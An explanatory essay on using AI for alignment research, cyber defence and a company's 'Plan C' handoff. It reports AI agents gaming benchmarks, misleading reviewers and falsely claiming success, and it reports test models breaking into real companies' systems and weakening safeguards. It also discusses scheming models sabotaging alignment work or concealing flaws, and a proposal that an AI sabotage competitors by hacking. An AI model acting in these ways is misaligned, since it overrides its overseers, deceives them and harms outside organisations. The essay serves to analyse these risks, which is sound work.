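Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed proposals. None of the methods behind the main results came from an attempt with detected cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that it would also fail to recognise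 in its own work.

The researchers then ran a test closer to what the companies' plans require. They had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only some of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of all ten faults. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released version of Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

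This is the best evidence so far that one generation of models can help align the next. It is still limited, because Sonnet 5 chose its data using the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the researchers did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also measured only ten known faults, and a model could do well on all of them and still be scheming.

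### What to automate first

These experiments support starting with problems that have a quick and reliable test. They provide much less evidence about conceptual research, which no experiment or proof can settle. In alignment, such research includes identifying dangers nobody has seen yet and deciding whether the evidence shows that a model is safe to deploy.

The agents mostly built on established ideas. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods used the same kind of training, based on a well-known earlier paper. Extending established ideas is often a sensible way to fix a known fault, but it may not help researchers who need a new way of thinking about the problem.

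Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that they can't test, although he expects safe superintelligence will need such work. He would therefore automate experimental research first and use it to make conceptual work easier to trust. Agents could run experiments on how to detect scheming, what happens inside models, and how an AI's behaviour changes as its tasks get harder. For instance, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones they can still check, which would help them predict its behaviour on problems too hard to check.

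In the first months of the window, a company could therefore give most measurable alignment problems to AI and move its own experts to designing tests and thinking about dangers that have no test yet. Wen and colleagues expect the main constraint on alignment research to shift from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing good evaluations. Companies also have a reason to invest in several tests at once, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark in the second study did not generalise.

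Some work will be slow even when its results can be measured. In 48 hours, an agent can complete up to 96 half-hour training runs, but only one experiment that takes two days. Chen and colleagues expect some serious faults to show up only when AI works on a task for days. Capability research may get faster feedback, so a company that begins with quick safety experiments also has to start the slow ones early.

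### Whether people can judge the results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people could judge alignment research done by AI, because they can't agree about research done by humans. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, he says that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thinks people would find it even harder to judge arguments from an alien mind that might be lying than from two honest humans.

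Carlsmith replies that an alignment MVP only needs to match top human experts. Anyone who thinks human experts could solve alignment must also think those experts could recognise good research at their own level. This argument helps, but he accepts that people judge human research partly by what they know about the researcher. They usually have good reason to believe a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but may not have the same reason with an AI.

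He also points out that companies will want AI to do work that is hard to judge in other fields, such as biology and business strategy, so they have a commercial reason to solve the problem. This is less reassuring when time is short, because a company that puts most of its AI labour into capability research may learn how to judge other kinds of work only when little time remains. Mistakes about safety may also be harder to correct, since a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get another chance after wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe.

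Bowkis and colleagues consider that final conclusion the hardest to reach. Researchers can't safely test whether an AI would take over by giving it a real opportunity, so they have to judge what indirect evidence shows about its behaviour. They then have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake.

Suppose a company estimates a 50% chance that its next model is scheming, then gets ten study results that are each twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the estimate should fall to about 0.1%. But if they all depend on the same assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, it should fall only to about 33%. A company that mistakenly treats the studies as independent could therefore reach a badly wrong conclusion even if each study is accurate by itself.

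Other sciences can correct such mistakes over time. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. With alignment, a company might deploy a misaligned model before anyone found the error.

Current models already give some reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests from earlier in 2026 that gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but that will become harder as agents take on work where the right answer is less obvious.

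Carlsmith's advice to begin with experiments is a good answer for faults that people can measure, and the 2026 studies support it. It doesn't answer the objection about the overall decision to trust a model. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has this problem too, so keeping AI out of alignment work wouldn't remove it. But a company that uses AI to produce evidence faster will also face that decision sooner, so its experts should start working on how to make the decision well while the agents are still running experiments.

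### Whether a scheming AI would help

All of this becomes harder if the AI is scheming. It could deliberately do alignment research badly to pass its aims on to its successors or to avoid having to give them up itself. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues analyse avoids this problem only by requiring that the first automated researcher isn't scheming.

Carlsmith gives three replies. First, he thinks the earliest AI systems able to do expert alignment research may not be schemers, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble today's models. Such systems may not need long-term aims, since an AI can carry out an experiment without caring about the future of the field. Second, people might be able to detect or prevent scheming with help from weaker AI. Third, as a last resort, people could use scheming AI for work they can check thoroughly while blocking its chances to do serious harm. Carlsmith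 calls this last option scary and thinks developers should use it, if at all, only until they can rule out scheming.

He made the prediction about early systems in 2025. Since then, OpenAI's agents have compromised its research infrastructure and weakened safeguards, and a few agents in Anthropic's experiments have tried to mislead a reviewer. None of these incidents proves that a model has hidden long-term aims, but a company shouldn't assume that its automated researchers will be honest. Checking their work protects experiments better than it protects conceptual research, where a scheming model could hide a bad argument among many plausible ones.

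Giving AI a different job first wouldn't remove the motive for sabotage, because, as Cotra points out, a scheming AI would also have reason to undermine biodefence or give bad advice. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, she considered a case in which AI helps only with capability research and deliberately fails at all the protective jobs. She hoped that companies would have to make this public and that governments would then slow development, but people would have to do the protective work without AI's help.

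But the opportunity for sabotage varies between jobs. Carlsmith worries less about judging AI's work in forecasting, cybersecurity and chip monitoring than in conceptual alignment research. That is a good reason to do some of those jobs alongside alignment research, especially while trust is low, but not to put alignment last, because research that detects or prevents scheming would make AI more useful for every other job.

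Alignment research can also give an AI more opportunities to do harm than some other work. It involves subjects such as computer security and human psychology, which a misaligned AI could use against people. Carlsmith replies that AI systems already learn about these subjects in ordinary training, so the extra risk seems worth taking. That is a reasonable answer about knowledge, but an automated alignment researcher may also need access to the systems that train its successors. Companies can reduce that danger by starting with experiments on small, isolated models, as both Anthropic studies mostly did.

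### The ordering error

Connor Leahy and co-authors (2024), whom Carlsmith quotes, call this plan an "ordering error" because "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs". They argue that people who plan to rely on AI never explain how anyone would solve alignment, and assume that unaligned AI will somehow do it along the way. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who would enhance human intelligence first, raise a similar objection.

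Carlsmith's main answer is that people need much less alignment at the start than at the end. They don't have to know how to make superintelligence safe before they use a weaker AI for research. Inside the sweet spot, they can also rely on limiting the AI's options, and they might learn enough about its motives before they have to depend on those motives.

He compares this to physics, where people could build an AI researcher without making many discoveries themselves. The comparison shows that automating a field doesn't always require solving its problems first. But physicists can often test an AI's theory without knowing much about the AI's aims, whereas people would partly use the results of alignment research to decide whether to trust the AI that produced them.

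The answer about different levels of alignment is stronger, and the experiments of 2026 give it some support. Sonnet 5 helped make a more capable model safer by the available tests, although nobody knows how to align superintelligence. So AI can do useful alignment work before anyone has a complete solution. But people need enough alignment, security and checking to use the first agents safely, and human researchers have to provide much of that before the window opens.

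The objection is harder to answer for later generations of AI. Eventually, an AI might write a safety argument that people can't follow, for a successor that they can't safely contain. If their only reason to accept the argument is trust in the AI that wrote it, they need to have established that trust already. Carlsmith hopes automated experiments will help them do this, but no experiment has yet tested this approach on AI that is much better than people at alignment research. Until one does, a company can reasonably use AI for the early steps, but it shouldn't treat success there as evidence that it can stop checking.

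## Head starts for cyber defenders in 2026

People have already tried cyber defence, one of the protective jobs on Cotra's list, on a large scale. Twice in 2026, AI companies discovered that their unreleased models could find serious weaknesses in the systems that protect computers, and gave some defenders time to respond before attackers had similar AI. Both head starts were small compared with the whole window, but they provide figures on how quickly AI can find weaknesses and how slowly people fix them.

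### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 by giving a group of technology and security companies a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model, which it had not released to the public (Nolan, 2026). The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, software flaws that attackers can use to break in. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could first.

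Anthropic's named launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more would join, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. That brought the total to about 200, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Starting with the makers of widely used software was sensible, because one repair by Microsoft can protect everyone who installs it.

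By 22 May, the partners and Anthropic had already found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

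Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. Anthropic's figures for serious flaws in these projects on 22 May fall steeply at each stage:

| Stage | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos estimated | 6,202 |
| People had assessed | 1,752 |
| People had confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| People had confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
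| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Anthropic sent about 175 of the 530 reports unchecked, at maintainers' request. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. And the people who repair open-source software already had too much to do.

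Later figures make the first reason less convincing. On 22 May, Anthropic's public ledger listed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 patches, as quoted by the security site Openwall (2026). About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in the ledger, or 0.8% of all the findings. By then, the 90 days had passed for everything Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 202 fixes were for those reports, maintainers had fixed only about 13% of the flaws. Unannounced repairs would raise that figure, but probably not enough to account for the rest.

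The ledger gained about 30 fixes a month between the two counts. At that rate, maintainers would need almost six years to deal with the 2,096 flaws they had received but not yet fixed, even if no new ones arrived. The wait should be shorter if Anthropic has missed many fixes or maintainers get more help. Finding more flaws would do little to shorten it.

Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies being able to change the code themselves, while open-source repairs usually go through volunteers. So part of the delay comes from a shortage of people, and funding for maintainers could have reduced it before Mythos existed. Anthropic has since begun working with Alpha-Omega,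 a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers handle reports, and many Glasswing partners now use Mythos to write patches as well as find flaws.

### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. At least one competitor seems to have come close sooner. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September, just under five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This does not prove that Astra matched Mythos. But Anthropic was clearly not the only company with models that could attack real systems, since OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI company Hugging Face by accident in July.

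Defenders may have had longer than five months before criminals could use comparable AI, because OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Their head start depends on every developer with such a model restricting it and preventing its theft. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published a letter warning of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". They thought organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter calls this period "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

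The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, doubts that Mythos gave its users much of an advantage. He denies that it finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without releasing the details. Mozilla's results don't settle this, since they compare Mythos with an older Anthropic model rather than a competitor's. The UK's AI Security Institute provides stronger evidence of a lead in carrying out attacks. It found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Anthropic itself says that publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Defenders may therefore have had little or no head start on ordinary flaws, and could have begun work earlier with the models they already had.

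### The weaknesses in cryptography

When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it can send the new version to all its users. Flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them, are harder to fix. Thousands of products may use the same algorithm, and each product's owner has to replace it.

In July, Anthropic gave an early sign of what AI could do in this field. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how the company's researchers had used Mythos to find a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. Mythos completed the HAWK research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

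People can't always check such results that quickly. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that anyone can run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it works. The AES result has no such simple test because it only makes an attack somewhat faster. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem.

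The more serious findings became public on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). Each company had been testing unreleased models when it discovered, independently of the other, that some of the cryptography used to secure the internet was weaker than people had thought. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to publish. The statement omits the names of the algorithms, the companies' methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

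VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that government officials and the leading companies had discussed the subject privately since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer algorithms use different mathematics, meant to withstand future quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA added that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other technology companies supported the guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*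 (2026).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. It had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

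### A replacement that already existed

Fortunately, defenders already had new cryptography to use in December. To prepare for quantum computers, the US standards agency NIST had spent about eight years choosing and testing its first post-quantum standards, which it published in 2024. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026) ordered a faster transition in June 2026 for the same reason. These preparations also protect against weaknesses that AI found first. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to the country's cybersecurity agency.

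Even so, replacing the rest will take years. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own transitions from several years away to the first half of 2027, and plan to finish their critical systems sooner. Google's target is 2029. Britain still expects organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the June order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. But Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition.

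Old equipment accounts for some of the delay. The NSA told organisations to identify devices they cannot update, and warned that buying more equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly replacements. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The rule does not fix machines already in use, but it stops agencies from adding more vulnerable ones to these systems. Agencies could have adopted it long before AI found anything.

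Intelligence services can also copy encrypted messages now and read them later, which the NSA says adversaries are already doing. Suppose attackers will be able to break an old encryption algorithm in 2032, and a hospital has to keep its patients' records private for ten years. The hospital would have needed to finish replacing the algorithm by 2022, because any record it sent with the old algorithm after that could become readable before its ten years are up.

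The new standards may not last forever either. On 30 November, Anthropic published research that weakened the mathematical case for two of them. The company found no practical attack, but became "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. These results are separate from the weaknesses that the two companies disclosed on 5 December, and the NSA kept recommending the same standards. Organisations should still prefer systems that let them easily change the algorithm again, because the next discovery could otherwise force them to restart a process that takes years.

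### Why repair determines when to start

| Step | Software flaws | Weak cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | Hundreds of serious flaws at most Glasswing partners within a month | About 60 hours for the attack on HAWK |
| Making a fix | About two weeks on average for a serious flaw, once a maintainer can work on it | Years, but suitable standards already existed |
| Putting it into use | Under the usual rules, users get about 45 days to install a patch before details of the flaw become public | About seven months at Anthropic and OpenAI, and around four years for Britain's highest-priority systems |

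HAWK was never in general use, so the discovery and transition times for cryptography come from different cases. The gap between the two times is still too large for faster AI to matter much. If AI could have found the December weaknesses in six hours instead of 60, Britain's four-year transition would have gained just over two days.

Repairs can also take up most of a head start. Suppose AI finds a flaw in hospital software in one day, an expert takes a week to confirm it, the developer takes two weeks to patch it, and hospitals take 90 days to test and install the patch. That takes 112 days in total. If attackers got comparable AI on 1 September, defenders would have to find a flaw by about 12 May to fix it in time. Glasswing began on 7 April, so defenders would have only the first five weeks of its almost five-month head start to find such flaws.

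Making the AI ten times faster would save less than a day of those 112. If hospitals could install patches in 30 days instead of 90, defenders would gain two months. They could work on faster patching before the AI was available, for example by setting up automatic updates and test copies of important systems. The same reasoning led Cotra to recommend stockpiling protective equipment before the window opens. Under Forethought's rule, defenders can leave some of the search for flaws to later models, but they need to build repair capacity early.

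Finding more flaws can even make things worse for a while. Each confirmed flaw adds to maintainers' work, and an attacker with a similarly capable model could find the same flaw before maintainers fix it. Defenders therefore have reason to search the most important software first and leave minor flaws until maintainers have time. They still have reason to keep searching, because attackers will not wait for maintainers to catch up.

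### The pause in cryptography research

The US government has tried to gain time by slowing discovery. A Reuters report carried by Geo News on 7 December, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on breaking cryptography at the NSA's request. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it the first look at significant findings.

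A pause could help if the main danger is theft, because nobody can steal an attack that a company has not developed. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also accepted that the government should decide how companies carry out this research and who sees the results.

But other countries can do the same mathematics. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources estimated that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese researchers have kept working, the pause has cut the American lead in this field by about two-thirds.

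A pause limited to one country could protect defenders for at most a few months of a transition that takes years. It would help most if organisations used those months to move their most important systems, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do, but they also need enough information to identify those systems. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government won't tell organisations which algorithms are affected, and argues that panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades.

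Without details, people have had to rely on hints. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed and told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of cryptography. In its guidance, the NSA does not say that anyone has broken either. Secrecy may keep attackers from learning where to look, but it also makes it harder for a hospital with a small budget to decide what to replace first.

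### Whether defenders could trust the AI

Glasswing shows that people can use an AI's findings without trusting the AI very much. When Mythos reported a serious flaw in open-source software, security experts tried to reproduce the flaw before they sent the report to the maintainers. They confirmed 90.6% of the reports they assessed and could discard the rest.

Checking the flaws an AI reports is easier than checking whether it left any out. A scheming model could report a thousand real flaws and hide ten to use later, and every report would pass inspection. Defenders could have several differently trained models examine the same code and compare the results, though this would not reveal flaws that all the models missed or concealed. There is no evidence that Mythos hid anything, but the accuracy of its reports doesn't rule that out.

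Events in the summer raised a more immediate question about how AI behaves while it works. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests measured hacking ability. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. TechSpot reports that the incidents involved six runs and three models, including Mythos 5, a successor to the preview that Glasswing's first partners used. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

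Other developers had similar problems. OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August). Google also confirmed intrusions (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September).

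Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further case, from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain the actions.

In September, Anthropic assessed its own four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. When discussing the first three incidents, Anthropic said it most wanted a model to recognise a real target and stop without being told to. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's admission that this happened in only one case.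 Anthropic also warned against drawing firm conclusions from a few isolated incidents, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, involved an intrusion. This figure doesn't show how often a model would stop if it had the chance to continue, because most of the other runs may never have brought a model into contact with a real organisation. Even this low rate would be too high for very large projects, since a million similar runs would produce about 43 with an intrusion.

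The assessment gives some reason to think the models were reckless rather than scheming. This matters for the choice of jobs, because a reckless model can still do useful work if people keep it away from systems it could damage. The companies failed to do that. Anthropic called its incidents a "failure of operational security" and found them only when it reviewed old test runs. The tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Security professionals approved by Anthropic can also use models without some of those safeguards, because defenders often need the abilities they block.

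Defenders can have an AI search a copy of a power company's code for vulnerabilities on an isolated computer, where it has little opportunity to do harm. But the repairs are the slow part, and to speed them up, defenders would have to let the AI install patches and change settings on the live network. The 2026 incidents are a good reason not to allow that yet, so defenders should plan for people to make most of the repairs and for the work to stay slow.

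## Plan C: how a company with a short lead would spend it

Cyber defenders lose weeks or months when people have to make every repair. The company with the most advanced AI may not have that long, because a less careful competitor could overtake it while its staff are still checking results. The company has to decide which jobs to do in the time it has, and when to stop checking and let its AI systems take over the work.

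How much time it has depends on how much governments and companies will give up for safety. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked the options by the political will they need:

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for safety work | One to three years |
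| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little computing power | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments, but they imply that political will greatly affects the risk. He still advised people to focus on improving Plans C and D, which depend mostly on AI companies' staff and leaders. That makes sense if the cooperation Plan A needs is unlikely to come in time.

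In 2026, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen developed Plan C further in an alignment roadmap, a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes how the world could develop superintelligence more safely. They call the roadmap a very rough draft. It assumes that a responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. The company's leaders would make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of a takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but they would still lean towards continuing and taking large risks to win.

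### The four phases

| Phase | What starts it | Main jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | It has already begun | Develop safety methods and ways to test them |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI makes research staff three times as fast, or can do nearly all of a research engineer's job | Use AI for safety research, gain time and improve the AI's judgment |
| Pause | AI has the lowest general ability sufficient for handoff | Make that AI trustworthy and competent enough to take over |
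| After handoff | People let the AI manage further development | The AI aligns its successors and deals with outside dangers |

During the preparation phase, AI systems are too weak to pose a major threat to humanity's survival or to transform safety research. The measurements from autumn 2026 don't clearly show whether this phase is over. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, so they could not do nearly all of an engineer's job. A separate test is whether AI has sped up the staff's work threefold. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but this doesn't settle the question. Progress also depends on chips, so the staff could have sped up by more than that.

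In the next phase, AI becomes very useful for safety work around the time scheming becomes a serious concern. The company has to get the AI to work as well as it can, which is called "elicitation" and is difficult when nobody can easily score the result. Until handoff, the company also has to supervise AI systems it can't yet trust.

Greenblatt and Larsen put safety research first among the jobs for this phase. The company should also use AI for jobs whose main benefit is to lengthen the window. AI could develop technology for verifying an international agreement, help governments stop dangerous AI from spreading, or demonstrate risks clearly enough that officials become willing to slow development. Greenblatt and Larsen also include military research, though they recognise that a misaligned AI might hijack the weapons. AI may not become good at some of these jobs until well after the phase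 begins.

Cyber defence and biodefence are prominent on Cotra's list, but they get less attention under Plan C than under Plans A or B. This is because the company will soon have to hand off to a very capable AI, however well it has protected hospitals and power grids. Greenblatt and Larsen would still have it make the easy improvements. A company with years to prepare would have more reason to build a stockpile or replace old equipment.

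After handoff, AI systems would do almost all the work of developing their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. People inside the company would no longer need an overall strategy. They should still be able to correct the AI and keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

Competitors would still be close behind. The AI would have to stop them from creating a misaligned superintelligence, and Greenblatt and Larsen describe four ways it might do so:

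- It could find a way to align superintelligence and share it. Competitors would probably use a cheap method, but not one that made them much slower.
- It could stay ahead of every competitor, though the cost of keeping itself aligned would slow it down.
- The company could support regulation that restricts other developers or makes them all use the same safety methods.
- It could sabotage competitors, for example by hacking them.

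If sabotage or regulation left one company in charge, its leaders could also gain the kind of extreme power that Forethought wants people to guard against early. Close supervision of the AI would not solve this problem, because the leaders could change the safeguards.

### Why the pause comes at the threshold for handoff

By default, the pause begins when AI has enough general ability that the company could hand work over to it if it were also trustworthy. At a minimum, the AI can automate AI research and continuing technical safety work, although the company may still have to strengthen some of the AI's skills. The threshold depends only on ability, so a scheming AI could also reach it. During the pause, the company stops increasing general capability and works on making handoff safe.

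As in Carlsmith's case for saving restraint, waiting should get more safety work out of each month. One estimate in the roadmap relates the speed of safety research to that of AI research staff:

speed-up of safety research = (speed-up of AI research staff)^0.6

Suppose the company can pause for three months. If it does so when AI makes its research staff three times as fast, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast, and the pause provides almost six months of ordinary safety work. If staff are 15 times as fast, the pause provides about 15 months of work, and at 100 times, almost four years. The roadmap predicts that safety research will lag further behind at high speeds, so almost four years is probably too high.

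In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt explains why the company shouldn't wait much beyond the threshold. More capable AI is more likely to be scheming and is harder for people to oversee and control. AI of roughly expert ability would already be very useful, since it might work more than 30 times as fast as a person. It could help decide whether to build anything smarter.

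The argument works only if the danger before the threshold is fairly low compared with the danger after it. That may not hold if AI becomes excellent at coding but stays poor at strategy and conceptual research, because it could then greatly speed up capability research before it is fit to take over. Larsen's 80% range for the speed-up of AI research at the threshold, which is very uncertain, is 5 to 100 times. At the upper end, the pause might begin after AI has left Carlsmith's sweet spot and already has a workable way to disempower people.

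### Reasons to pause earlier or later

A company might have to pause before the threshold if it can't supervise its AI safely until then. Greenblatt and Larsen would still accept some of the danger of continuing to keep more time for the handoff. A company with an unusually long lead could pause early and still have enough time left when it reached the threshold.

Poor security can also make an early slowdown sensible. If Chinese developers rely mostly on models and methods stolen from American companies, they will slow down when the Americans do. American companies that coordinated could then slow to the pace China would have managed alone, while keeping almost all of their lead.

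A company might go beyond the threshold before handing off if it were confident that its methods would prevent scheming in more capable models, or if limited AI ability were slowing its safety research. Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect limited ability to be the usual problem. If people need a month to understand a new safety method well enough to trust it, a smarter AI that invents the method in a day instead of a week saves little time.

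The company could also keep developing AI up to the most capable system it can supervise, then use that system for a project such as brain emulation, which Greenblatt considers almost hopeless under Plan C. Or it could stop increasing capability, let competitors overtake it, and spend all its resources on safety research that they could use. This would show governments that the company was serious, but its competitors might ignore the research. Greenblatt and Larsen think company leaders would be very unlikely to agree.

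Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to handle the timing badly. A company might race past the threshold and then refuse to hand off because it wants to keep people involved. But if its AI makes a hundred important research decisions an hour and staff approve them after reading a summary, people are no longer managing development, even though nobody decided they should stop. Greenblatt and Larsen would prefer the company to measure how close it is to the threshold and make the handoff a deliberate choice.

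A company also doesn't have to hand over everything to AI at once. Greenblatt suggests it could trust AI with some tasks while people continue to do or check others. If AI was good at safety research but poor at strategy, for instance, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later system was ready. But they couldn't do this for long if AI systems working many times faster had to wait for those decisions.

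### Dividing the lead

The company shouldn't spend its whole lead on the pause, because the AI will need some of that time afterwards. A longer pause improves the chance that the AI is trustworthy when it takes over. But if a competitor is about to overtake the company by then, even a trustworthy AI may have to cut corners.

Imagine a company with a three-month lead. Without a pause, it has a 60% chance of handing off to an AI that is scheming or not competent enough, and each month of the pause halves that chance. A good AI succeeds 97% of the time if it has three months left, but only 20% of the time if it has none. If we count a bad handoff as a complete failure, the choice looks like this:

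| Length of pause | Time left for the AI | Chance of a good handoff | Chance that a good AI succeeds | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 40% | 97% | 39% |
| 1 month | 2 months | 70% | 95% | 67% |
| 2 months | 1 month | 85% | 90% | 77% |
| 3 months | None | 92.5% | 20% | 19% |

With these invented numbers, the company should pause for two months. Using the last month as well would make a good handoff slightly more likely but leave the AI no time to do anything about the company's competitors. A real company would not know these probabilities, and Greenblatt expects it would have to guess from the evidence available at the time.

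The time an AI needs after handoff depends on how much extra work it takes to keep each generation aligned and competent. This extra work resembles the safety tax Cotton-Barratt describes. Suppose an AI working only on capability would need two months to become capable enough to make the situation stable. If staying safe adds 50% to the work, it needs three months. Greenblatt thinks the extra work could be negligible or ten times as much as the capability research.

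If the AI starts with one month and needs three, it could gain the other two by negotiating with competitors or helping governments make policy. It could also share better alignment methods, so that a competitor that did catch up would be less dangerous. These steps don't all have to happen at once, as long as the AI gains time faster than it uses it.

### What the 90% estimate assumes

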